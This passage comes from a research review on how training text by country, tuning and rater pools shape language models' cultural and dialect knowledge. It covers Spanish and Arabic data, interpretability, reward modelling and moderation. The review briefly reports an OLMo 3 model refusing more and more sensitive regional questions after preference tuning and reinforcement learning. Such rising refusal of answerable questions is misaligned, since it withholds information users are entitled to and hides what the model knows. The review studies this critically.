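Another method assigns web pages to countries by their addresses, so a page whose address ends in .nz counts as New Zealand's. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (Dunn, 2021) used it to sort 16.65 billion words from the web. North Africa has 3.4% of the world's population but supplied 0.7% of the words, while the Middle East has 4.5% and supplied 4.0%. Brazil has 2.8% of the population and supplied 1.3% of the words, while the rest of South America has 2.9% and supplied 7.0%. These counts combine all the languages in each region, so they give only a rough indication of each region's share of the Arabic or Portuguese text.

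Counting national addresses makes the American share too small, because it drops every address ending in .com and few American sites use .us. North America ends up with only 1.4% of the words. Since counting servers has the opposite effect, the range of possible values for the American share is wide.

*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to identify which countries web pages come from. It searched the web addresses of all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public pretraining collections, for signs of a country, and could place only 25.6% of them. Even among the most trusted labels, only 41% matched the country declared in the page's code, and 22% matched the server's country. Britain came out as the largest source of English text, presumably because British sites often end in .uk while American ones end in .com.

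Al Ghussin and colleagues also compared what countries write about in the same language by sorting topics into 14 cultural categories. The Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.079 between Egypt and Morocco and 0.071 between India and the United States. The Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking pairs they highlighted were closer, at 0.035 and 0.028. Random halves of one country's text were usually less than 0.002 apart, so chance doesn't explain the differences between countries. But the automatic category matched the human annotators' agreed category only 22% of the time, and a third of the country collections took more than half their text from a single website. The comparison also covers topics rather than opinions, so it supports the idea that text from Egypt and Morocco differs but doesn't show whether the two countries differ on obedience.

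CEREAL, a collection of Spanish text, provides estimates of how much text comes from each of 21 countries. Spain accounts for 52% of the 94 billion tokens, Argentina for 14%, Mexico for 11% and Chile for 7% (reproduced in Kawasaki, 2026, *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*). Mexico has more than twice Spain's population but less than a quarter as much text.

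By these shares, if Spain and Mexico were the only two countries, Spain would supply 82% of the text. Weighting the survey's figures by text gives a rough average for each value. For obedience (41% in Spain and 57% in Mexico), the average is 44%, which is 3 points from Spain's figure and 13 from Mexico's. For unselfishness (5% and 39%), it is 11%, which is 6 points from Spain's figure and 28 from Mexico's. Weighting by population instead would bring the averages closer to Mexico's figures.

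Portuguese seems to lean the other way, towards a former colony, Brazil. Rodríguez, Gamallo and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Underrepresented Varieties* that Brazilian text tends to dominate large collections at the expense of European and African Portuguese, though they don't give each variety's share.

### Which English speakers models predict best

If nobody knows where the training text came from, a model's predictions can provide indirect evidence. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, collected English tweets from 927 places in 130 countries. To keep topics similar across samples, they built every sample from one tweet for each of the same 250 common words. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, in two families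 of older base models, OPT and BLOOM.

The table gives the average perplexity for some of the countries, in standard deviations from the overall mean. Negative values mean the model predicts the country's tweets better than average.

| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
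| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Both model families fit American and British tweets best, as one would expect if those countries supplied much of the training text. But the rest of the order doesn't follow the page counts. India had over a hundred times as many pages as Nigeria in the C4 sample, yet both models predicted Nigerian tweets much better than Indian ones. C4 is not the collection either family was trained on, and its server counts are unreliable, but a discrepancy this large suggests that something besides the amount of text matters. Indian and Filipino tweets may simply contain more words from other languages.

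Dunn and colleagues found no clear relationship between a country's perplexity and its population or income per person. International air travel, their measure of how well connected a place is, did not explain the pattern either. Mor-Lan and colleagues did find that models favour countries with more speakers, but they tested which country's facts a model gives, whereas perplexity measures how well it predicts local writing. A model could predict Australian tweets easily and still answer every English speaker as if they were American.

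### More online text and better survey answers

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether models represent values better in languages with more online text. They selected 21 country-language pairs from the World Values Survey, with 94 questions for each. GPT-4o answered in the country's language as if it were a citizen of that country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that average.

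The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates, and 72% for the earlier GPT-4-turbo. Languages with the least online text had more than five times the error rate of those with the most. The researchers suggest that OpenAI relied less on web text for GPT-4o, which would explain why the link is weaker for that model. Both models are well behind current ones, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

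Kazemi and colleagues mostly avoided shared languages because they reasoned that a language such as Spanish would combine the values of many countries, making it hard to isolate the effect of the amount of text. Most of the languages they studied, such as Japanese, Burmese and Amharic, are spoken largely in one country. Their finding that more text goes with fewer errors is based mainly on these languages, so it can't be applied to Honduras or Morocco, because most Spanish and Arabic text comes from other countries.

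They did include English, Spanish and Portuguese, and the correlation weakened when they removed these three. They saw this as a sign of "spillover", meaning that a country benefits from text that others write in its language. This is plausible, and the formula with λ predicts it when countries agree. Text from Mexico can help a model answer for Spain on good manners, which the two countries value about equally, but it would make the model's answers worse on unselfishness, where the two differ.

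The correlation could also be weaker without English simply because English is an outlier. It has 49.7% of websites, far more than any other language in the study, and removing an extreme value usually lowers a correlation. The definition of an error also hides differences between countries with similar averages. If two countries average 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, an answer of 4.5 counts as correct for both. For a country that averages 2, a model answer of 3 counts as an error, but for a country that averages 8, an answer of 5 does not.

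### Words in 21 Spanish-speaking countries

Kawasaki's study compares Spanish-speaking countries, using a database in which local linguists recorded the words that people in each of 21 countries mainly use for 934 things, such as *coche* for a car in Spain. The prompts tell the model which country it is from, so they test what it knows about that country's usage rather than which country it defaults to. In one format, the model answers whether it usually uses a given word. In the other, it picks all the words it would use from a list. The study tested ten models in both formats.

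Spain scored highest for eight of the ten models in the yes–no format and for nine in the multiple-choice format. The table shows Kawasaki's country scores averaged over the ten models. Both scores have a maximum of 1. Lexical distance ranges from 0, when two countries use the same words, to 1, when they share none.

| Country | Web text (billion tokens) | Yes–no score | Multiple-choice score | Lexical distance from Spain |
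|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 48.8 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Argentina | 12.8 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Mexico | 10.8 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Chile | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Colombia | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Peru | 2.9 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Across all 21 countries, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the average score is 0.68 in the yes–no format but only 0.31 in multiple choice. Similarly, in Kawasaki's regressions, the amount of text generally had a stronger association with yes–no scores than lexical distance from Spain did, but a weaker one with multiple-choice scores.

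Equatorial Guinea has by far the least text but ranks third in multiple choice. Kawasaki suggests that models do well there because the country's vocabulary is close to Spain's, not necessarily because they know anything specific about it. In the formula with λ, borrowing works when the countries are similar. But Equatorial Guinea ranks last in the yes–no format, where the model sees one word at a time and has no alternatives to compare.

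Chile has the fourth-largest amount of text but the lowest multiple-choice score for every model. Kawasaki points to its distinctive vocabulary, much of which may be more common in speech than on the web. The answer key may also be part of the problem, because better models barely improve the score for Chile. GPT-4o scored about twice as high as the small Qwen2.5 7B for Spain (0.50 and 0.25), but the two were almost level for Chile (0.15 and 0.13). Kawasaki acknowledges that annotation errors could contribute to differences between countries. A faulty key for Chile would also exaggerate its distance from Spain, and therefore the apparent effect of distance.

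An earlier test also supports this. Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, asked nine models 30 questions about grammar and vocabulary in seven varieties of Spanish. GPT-4o got nine of the ten vocabulary questions right for Chile, compared with seven for Mexico and Central America. Ten questions are very few, but the result is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o knows Chilean vocabulary worst.

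Mayor-Rocher and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.94 between a variety's average score and its amount of text in CEREAL. That correlation is based on seven data points, and one of them, Spain, has both the highest score and about half of all the text. Kawasaki ran a much larger test, also using CEREAL for the amount of text, and found a weaker relationship that depended on the format.

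### Questions about Latin American culture

Spain's advantage extends from words to cultural facts. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) built LatamQA, a set of over 26,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about Latin American countries. Typical questions ask which Mexican state a dish comes from or what role a healer has in Mapuche culture. They also made a similar set for Spain.

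When the questions were in Spanish, all nine models scored higher on Spain than on Latin America. The gap ranged from 2.2 points for Mistral-large (87.6% and 85.4%) to 10.3 points for Qwen2.5-14B (79.1% and 68.8%). Even PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 86.9% on Spain and 82.0% on Latin America.

The two sets may not be equally difficult, though. To collect articles, the researchers started from a page such as "Culture of Chile" and followed its subcategories five levels down. For Spain, which had many more articles, they stopped at three. Articles further down probably cover more obscure subjects, so some of the gap may be due to obscurity rather than country. Matching the articles by depth or number of readers would help show whether it is.

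### Amount of text as a possible cause

Spain has the most text and usually the best scores, but the simple averaging described earlier can't explain its advantage in these tests. Kawasaki's prompts name the country, and LatamQA's questions often do, so an ideal predictor would ignore text from other countries. If having more text does cause the advantage, it must do so by improving what a model learns about each country, as a higher λ would.

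Other causes could produce the same correlation. A country with a large publishing industry also has more dictionaries, encyclopedia articles and foreign coverage that explicitly describe its words and customs. A model may learn more from a thousand such pages than from a million pages of product listings. Test authors may also find it easier to write clear questions about a well-documented country. Kawasaki also warns against a causal reading because the correlation covers only 21 countries and CEREAL may not resemble the models' training data.

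A direct test would be to train the same model several times, changing only one country's share of the text. The two formulas predict different results. If text from Chile replaces some of Spain's, answers to Spanish-language prompts that name no country should shift towards Chile and become worse for Spain. Answers to prompts that name Chile should improve because the model has more Chilean text to learn from. But if nothing in the added pages identifies them as Chilean, the model can't connect them with the country's name, and only the answers to prompts that name no country should change.

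## How models encode language and country, and what later training changes

To study how a model stores what it learns from a country's text, researchers examine the numbers the model computes while it answers. The amount of training text from that country does not show this. If the computations are nearly the same for Spain and Mexico, the model may have trouble distinguishing the two countries. Instruction tuning and preference tuning then influence which of the stored views a user gets.

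### Tracing the features behind an answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes thousands of numbers for every token, each the activity of one neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of a layer with a large set of more specific features. One feature might be active on text about football and another on text in Spanish.

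Because the transcoder imitates the layer's calculation, researchers can work out how strongly each active feature influences later features and the next word. They can then draw a graph with features as points and influences as lines. *Circuit Tracing* explains that this graph describes a "replacement model" that only approximates the original, so a traced path may miss or distort some steps.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, used this kind of graph to compare countries. They took 50 questions from BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and turned each into an unfinished sentence such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". They prepared every sentence for seven countries and in seven language varieties, and ran them all through Gemma 2 2B, a small base model. After scaling the influences in each graph to add up to 1, they calculated

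overlap = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of line i in the two graphs, with 0 for a missing line. If the graphs share a total weight s, the overlap is s / (2 − s), so an overlap of 0.60 means they share three quarters of their weight.

The model's internal paths for questions about the United States and the United Kingdom overlapped by 0.56 in English, and those for Spain and Mexico overlapped by 0.60 in Spanish. For the same country in unrelated languages, the overlap was only about 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers conclude that the language of a question affects the model's internal path much more than the country does.

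| Countries in the questions | American English | Spanish (Spain) | Korean (South Korea) | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Spain and Mexico | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| South Korea and North Korea | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Spain and China | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| United States and China | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

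The two Koreas are an exception. Questions about them overlapped considerably in English, Spanish and Chinese, but by only 0.10 in the South Korean variety of Korean and 0.04 in the North Korean one. Cho and colleagues do not identify the cause. The countries' names may be part of the reason, since in English they differ only in "South" and "North", while in Korean they are quite different words.

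### What overlap can't prove

Country names may affect the overlaps for the other countries too. In American English, the seven countries form two groups. The United States, the United Kingdom and the two Koreas overlap with one another by 0.30 to 0.56, and Spain, Mexico and China by 0.43 to 0.54. Overlap between the groups never exceeds 0.19. Cultural similarity is unlikely to explain why North Korea is grouped with the United States. The names may explain it, because an English sentence needs at least two words for "the UK" or "North Korea" and only one for "Spain" or "China". Some of the overlap therefore probably reflects the form of the sentence, so the 0.60 overlap between Spain and Mexico is weak evidence that the model represents the two countries as similar.

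A high overlap also doesn't mean the model confuses two countries. It could use the same features to recognise that a question is about a footballer, and a few different ones to choose the name. The comparison covers the paths but not the answers, and its questions are about facts rather than values.

The very low overlap between languages is harder to reconcile with other research. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models use consistent internal circuits for equivalent questions in different languages, even without a dominant language in the training data. The researchers could change a model's output language by intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers. Cho and colleagues' measure covers the whole path from input to output, so both findings could hold if models handle each language separately near the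 input and the output but share some processing in between.

Larger models may also depend less on the language of the question than Gemma 2 2B, which is very small. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that language-independent circuits were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. Depending less on language could help a model use facts it learned in English when it answers in Arabic, but it would not by itself help the model distinguish Egypt from Morocco.

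### Disabling neurons for one country

A more direct test is to disable part of a model and see which answers change. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, did this with three models that answer questions about images. For each of 25 cultural groups, they looked for neurons that were active more often on that group's questions than on any other group's, and disabled the top 1%. They used only English questions, to keep language separate from culture.

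In one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, disabling a group's own neurons lowered accuracy on its questions by 5.5 points on average and changed 12.6% of the answers. Disabling another group's neurons lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and changed 4.3% of the answers. Disabling random neurons changed 4.7%, so the effect was fairly specific across cultures in general.

The effect of disabling a country's neurons was less specific to that country among Spanish-speaking countries. The researchers repeated the test with Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Spain and Uruguay as separate groups. Disabling a country's own neurons lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for Mexico and 5.1 for Chile, but had a negligible effect for some of the others. Disabling one country's neurons often changed between 7.5% and 12% of the answers about another, while disabling Chile's own neurons changed 12.0% of the answers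 about Chile.

The questions were in English, so Spanish prompts can't explain these side effects. The model seems to use some neurons for several Spanish-speaking countries and others that are more specific to one. The samples are small, though. Mexico's loss of 6.8 points is a net loss of 11 questions out of 162, and Chile's is 6 out of 117. A changed answer also isn't necessarily worse, and questions about pictures of food and landmarks are very different from questions about values such as obedience.

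Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on six text models. They disabled the neurons that contributed most to answers about one country and ranked 16 countries and regions by how much accuracy fell, with 1 for the largest fall. When they disabled Mexico's neurons, Mexico had an average rank of 1.2 and Spain came second at 3.8. But Indonesia was close behind at 4.0, so the shared language may not explain Spain's high rank.

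The English-speaking countries differed more. When the researchers disabled the neurons for the United Kingdom, the United States had an average rank of 5.2 and Nigeria 9.7. When they disabled the neurons for the United States, the United Kingdom averaged 5.7 and Nigeria 11.0. The other 15 places average about 9, so Nigeria was no more affected than a typical country, even though it uses English. In these models, the overlap between countries apparently doesn't follow language alone.

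The neuron most specific to Iran contributed positively to only 38% of the questions about Iran. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that country-specific neurons hold pieces of knowledge rather than signal which country a question is about.

The evidence on values is weaker. Yamamoto and colleagues saw no clear pattern by country on a test of etiquette. They also identified a set of neurons, less than 1% of the total, that matter for all cultures. Disabling these in Gemma 3 12B cut accuracy on everyday facts from 64% to 38% (guessing would give 25%). The model's score for predicting World Values Survey answers fell only from 64 to 58, and it rose slightly in two of the six models.

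Researchers also disagree about how separately models encode culture and language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) classified 56.7% of culture-specific neurons as at least partly independent of language. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the separation in Gemma 3 12B. When they disabled the neurons that the original study's method identified, scores on their cultural tests barely changed. However, they used an instruction-tuned version of the model, while the original study used the base version.

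### Who writes the examples and rates the replies

A model that has learned how Nigerians and Americans differ still has to give some answer when the user names no country. Instruction tuning and preference tuning affect which answer it gives, and because they use far less text than pretraining, a small group of people can influence it considerably.

An American writing an example answer about a child who won't obey will probably give advice that sounds ordinary in the United States, and has no reason to label it American. Training on many such answers teaches the model to give the same advice to anyone who asks in English. If the answers are also translated into Spanish for training, the model learns to give American advice to both Mexicans and Spaniards.

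Preference tuning can turn a modest majority among the raters into a nearly uniform answer. Many developers train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r, to predict which of two replies raters will prefer:

P(reply 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Say that 80% of the raters come from country A, where 70% prefer reply 1, and 20% come from country B, where 70% prefer reply 2. Overall, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% prefer reply 1. A reward model that doesn't know the country fits this with a score difference of ln(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49. The standard training objective then multiplies the odds of reply 1 over reply 2 by

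e^((r₁ − r₂) / β)

The constant β limits how far training moves the model. With β = 0.1, the odds of reply 1 grow about 134-fold, so a model that initially gave both replies equally often would give reply 1 more than 99% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this limit, but it still moves the model toward reply 1, including for users in B, where most raters preferred the other reply.

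Hiring equal numbers of raters from each country would bring the score difference to zero. That removes the bias towards A, but users in B still don't get the reply that most raters there prefer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which discusses Malaysia, similarly argues that a diverse pool of raters can still produce a reward model with one dominant view if training collapses their disagreement into a single score. The reward model can learn different scores for A and B only if it is given the country each rating applies to.

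The role developers give raters also matters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles, in which raters extend the designers' own judgements, provide evidence, or have authority of their own. Raters in Cairo who apply guidelines from California add little Egyptian opinion. Coyne recommends separating the dimensions that people rate and choosing a suitable role for raters on each. On a question about parenting, for instance, developers could set the standard for factual accuracy themselves and let local raters decide what counts as good advice.

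*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one general reward model predicted the choices of raters in seven countries. It correctly predicted 51.6% of Mexican choices and 54.5% of Chilean ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among four English-speaking countries, its accuracy was 56.6% for New Zealand, 59.6% for Australia, 60.4% for Canada and 64.1% for South Africa.

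Low accuracy can mean that a country's raters want something different, or that they disagree with one another. Further training on each country's own ratings raised accuracy to 60.9% for Mexico and 60.0% for Chile, so the local ratings contained patterns the original model hadn't learned. But the same training lowered accuracy for South Africa to 61.8%, and no country rose above 66%. Much of the remaining disagreement may therefore be between individuals rather than countries.

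### American, Indian and Nigerian English

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Mistral models before and after these later stages. The models have about 7 billion parameters and are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4, not people, supplied the preference ratings for three of the four preference-tuned models. One set of example answers was 99.9% English, and another was 87% English and 2.5% Spanish. Ryan and colleagues note that most developers of human-written preference data had stopped reporting who their raters were.

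One test asked models to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which American, Indian or Nigerian speakers gave hints in English. The base models guessed right about 5% to 8% of the time for all three groups. Instruction tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between varieties of English grew from about one point to as much as 17.1, and preference tuning then changed little.

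Tuning raised accuracy for all three varieties, but most for the American one. The similar scores before tuning don't show that the base models understood the varieties equally well, because accuracy of 8% is too low for a 17-point gap to appear. Some of the difference after tuning may therefore have already existed in the base models.

In a second test, Ryan and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options for 245 questions with survey responses from seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. After tuning, they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. All the models made the same switch. Their answers also shifted toward American opinion relative to Jordanian and Chinese opinion, but not significantly relative to Australian opinion.

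Tuning therefore had different effects for different English-speaking countries. However, the shift is in the views a model gives by default. The test did not prompt the model to answer as a Nigerian, so the shift is not evidence that the model lost information about what Nigerians think.

A bias in the reward model doesn't always reach the tuned model. Ryan and colleagues gave one reward model 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, with each of 181 countries as the answer. Its ranking of the countries closely matched Americans' opinions of other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (rank correlation of 0.93). But the language model tuned with it did not adopt that ranking and stayed close to its base model. The researchers' explanation is that the preference tuning included no questions of this kind, so the reward model's scores never affected the answers to them.

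*Value Drifts* (2025) also suggests that the example answers used in tuning shape a model's stances. It followed these stances throughout tuning and found that instruction tuning changed them strongly and very early, while preference tuning on a common dataset changed them little. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, moved towards neutral answers, while models trained on another set, Alpaca, more often supported the proposition in question. Developers use both sets to teach models to follow instructions in general, not to teach values. The study did not compare countries, but it shows that examples chosen for another purpose can set a model's default opinion.

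Preference tuning can still hide information. Zahraei and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 refused to answer 29 sensitive questions about Middle Eastern and North African countries 9% of the time after instruction tuning, 19% after preference tuning, and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became more accurate, rising from 0.60 to 0.67 on a 0-to-1 scale. Refusals also varied by country. Across all the models, Palestine had both the most accurate answers and the highest refusal rate, at 35%. An evaluation that leaves out refusals can therefore miss a difference that the model has learned but doesn't express.

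Mor-Lan and colleagues found that, on factual questions, tuning led models to give more American answers but also spread their other answers more evenly across the countries that share a language. Later training evidently doesn't always narrow a model's answers to one country.

### Losing local answers while sharing knowledge

Developers often want a model to give the same answer in every language. If it knows in English what percentage of the body is water, it should know in Spanish too. Training for this consistency can also teach the model to ignore differences it should keep, such as those between countries' emergency numbers. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured both effects in Gemma 3 12B, using academic questions with one correct answer everywhere and BLEnD questions with the country's name removed.

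The researchers tested four methods in six languages, including Spanish and Arabic. One trains the model on 6,000 English example answers and their machine translations. Another rewards it for having similar internal activity for a sentence and its translation. A third teaches it to prefer replies in the language of the question. The fourth leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity to make it more like the activity for English text.

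All four methods raised the average score on academic questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered the score on local questions. The method that teaches the model to reply in the user's language had the largest local loss, 3.4 points, and gained 1.9 points on academic questions. Replying in the right language does not guarantee a local answer. Training on translated examples lowered local accuracy the least, but it also led the model to give the same answers in every language.

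Some of the lost knowledge was still in the models. Han and colleagues measured the average difference in a model's activity between questions with and without the country's name, then added that difference when the model answered a question without the name. This raised the local score of the model trained on translated examples from 46.9% to 48.1%. In a deeper layer, they could combine this method with steering towards English, and the combination improved both academic and local scores. The models with the strongest alignment between languages recovered less, and the researchers conclude that some of the loss is permanent.

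Training also made the models choose answers associated with the United States or Britain more often when the question was in another language. Steering reduced this by up to four points. Even with steering, the model without alignment training chose such answers 30.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four options.

For Spanish, the local answer was always Spain's. A model that switched from Mexico's answer to Spain's would count as better localised, even though a user in Mexico would get a worse reply. Han and colleagues measured a trade-off between English and other languages, and a method that improved it could leave the gap between Mexico and Spain unchanged or widen it.

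## Effects on users, and whether national averages are the right target

Survey scores measure how far a model's answers are from a country's opinions, but not how that gap harms users. Content moderation and writing assistance offer more direct evidence, because a model that assumes the wrong country can remove someone's post or change what they write.

### Disagreement about hateful posts

People in different English-speaking countries often disagree about which posts are hateful. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts, each labelled by five people from each of five countries: Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The majority decided each country's label. An existing, mostly American collection supplied 980 of the posts, and the rest were Reddit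 and YouTube comments from the other four countries.

The panels from all five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. The Australian and British panels agreed most often (83.7%), and the Singaporean and South African panels least often (74.0%). In one disagreement, the Australian and British panels labelled a complaint about Malays being "holier than thou" as hateful, but the panel in Singapore, where Malays are a sizeable minority, did not.

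Much of this disagreement has little to do with countries. Lee and colleagues drew panels of five at random from all the annotators, and two such panels agreed on about 81% of posts. Two countries agreed on 78.8% on average. Differences between countries therefore added about two points of disagreement on average, and seven for Singapore and South Africa. Sarcasm was the most common source of disagreement in the disputed posts the researchers examined. The fairest baseline would be two panels from the same country, but CREHate has only five labels per country for each post, enough for only one panel.

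GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, matched the American labels most often (80.6%) and the Singaporean ones least often (74.7%). Britain, Australia and South Africa were in between, at 78% to 80%. GPT-3.5 matched the British labels best, and the three smaller models showed no significant difference between countries. Singapore's annotators agreed with one another less than the other countries' annotators did, which makes their majority label harder to predict. But even on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 matched 87.1% of the Singaporean labels, compared with 95.3% of the American ones.

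Naming the country changed between 6.5% and 8% of GPT-4's answers but did not bring them closer to local judgement. When the prompt asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore, GPT-4 matched 73.3% of the Singaporean labels, slightly fewer than when the prompt named no country.

A much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, has a related problem in Arabic. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled them for sexism. GPT-5.6 Terra too often classified religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist. Including the annotators' definition of sexism in the prompt made this error less frequent, but it was still too common. Smaller Arabic models trained on the labelled comments had fairly similar overall scores but made the opposite mistake,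 missing implicit sexism. A platform that chose a model by overall score could therefore remove legitimate religious speech or leave abuse online.

The models also did worse on Egyptian comments, and neither the share of sexist or disputed comments nor the strength of the dialect fully explained this. Three people labelled the Egyptian comments, and nobody from Saudi Arabia or Morocco labelled the same ones, so the difference could come from the annotators, the comments or the models. Having all nine annotators label a shared set would help separate these causes.

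Mistakes of this kind are more harmful when few people review a model's decisions. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined tweets from one day in September 2022, about 0.29% of which were hateful. GPT-5.1 could find most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones. The researchers then simulated moderation with the number of moderators that Twitter had reported for each language. In the simulation, English, French and German users saw meaningfully less hate speech, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". The researchers recommend that models rank posts for human review instead of deciding which ones to remove. When countries share a language, platforms would still have to decide which country the reviewers should come from.

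### Writing with an American default

AI suggestions can change how people write even when they are free to reject them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 randomly chosen Indians and 29 randomly chosen Americans received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key or ignore by typing on.

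| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, Indians (seconds) | 278 | 180 |
| Average time per text, Americans (seconds) | 232 | 161 |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a classifier guessing the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who wrote about an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
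| Indians who wrote about Christmas | 12.5% | 13.9% |

Both groups wrote faster with the suggestions, with no significant difference in the time saved. The Indians relied on them more, as suggested text made up 53% of what they wrote, compared with 42% for the Americans. The Americans gained more speed per accepted suggestion, but that measure divides by the number of accepted suggestions, which lowers the figure for anyone who accepts many.

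The similarity score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Agarwal and colleagues also compared texts written with suggestions in one country with texts written without them in the other, to see which group's writing moved towards the other's. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards the Americans' unaided writing more than they moved the Americans' writing towards the Indians' unaided writing, although both effects were small.

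Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, warn that similarity scores of this type can rise simply because texts get longer. That probably doesn't explain the result here, since the four groups wrote texts of similar length. More seriously, the significance test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they came from only 118 people, so the very small p-value overstates the evidence for a change.

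The emails provide some support from a different measure. A classifier was 60% accurate on the emails written with suggestions, and always guessing "Indian" would have been about 55% accurate, so it could barely tell the two groups apart. Emails about leave don't usually mention national foods or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have affected style as well as subject matter. But this result is based on only 65 emails.

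There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. The first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly changed. The first suggested food was always pizza or sushi, and three Indians who saw suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of those who didn't. The share of people who chose an Indian public figure fell from 13 of 24 without suggestions to 16 of 36 with them, which could easily be chance.

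The clearest examples show a loss of detail. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. Another, with suggestions, wrote of family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Participants who wrote about biryani with suggestions left out regional recipes and side dishes and added phrases about rich flavours. The passages written with suggestions contain nothing false, but someone who had never attended Diwali or cooked biryani could have written them.

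The cause seems to be partly the country GPT-4o assumes by default. When Agarwal and colleagues tested the prompt before the experiment, the model gave Western suggestions at first but switched to Indian ones once the text contained Indian context. It evidently had some of the relevant knowledge but did not use it until the user had typed enough to reveal the country. Cultural mismatch between tool and user also matters across languages. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), an experiment with Japanese and American participants, drafts changed people's style most when the AI and the user were mismatched.

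### Safety ratings and cultural zones

Developers also use human ratings to decide which content is unsafe, and the raters' backgrounds affect the result. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that report both where raters come from and characteristics such as age and gender. Only eight qualified. The researchers assigned each rater to one of the zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map and modelled the ratings as

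rating = baseline + age, gender and ethnicity + cultural zone + rater + item + error

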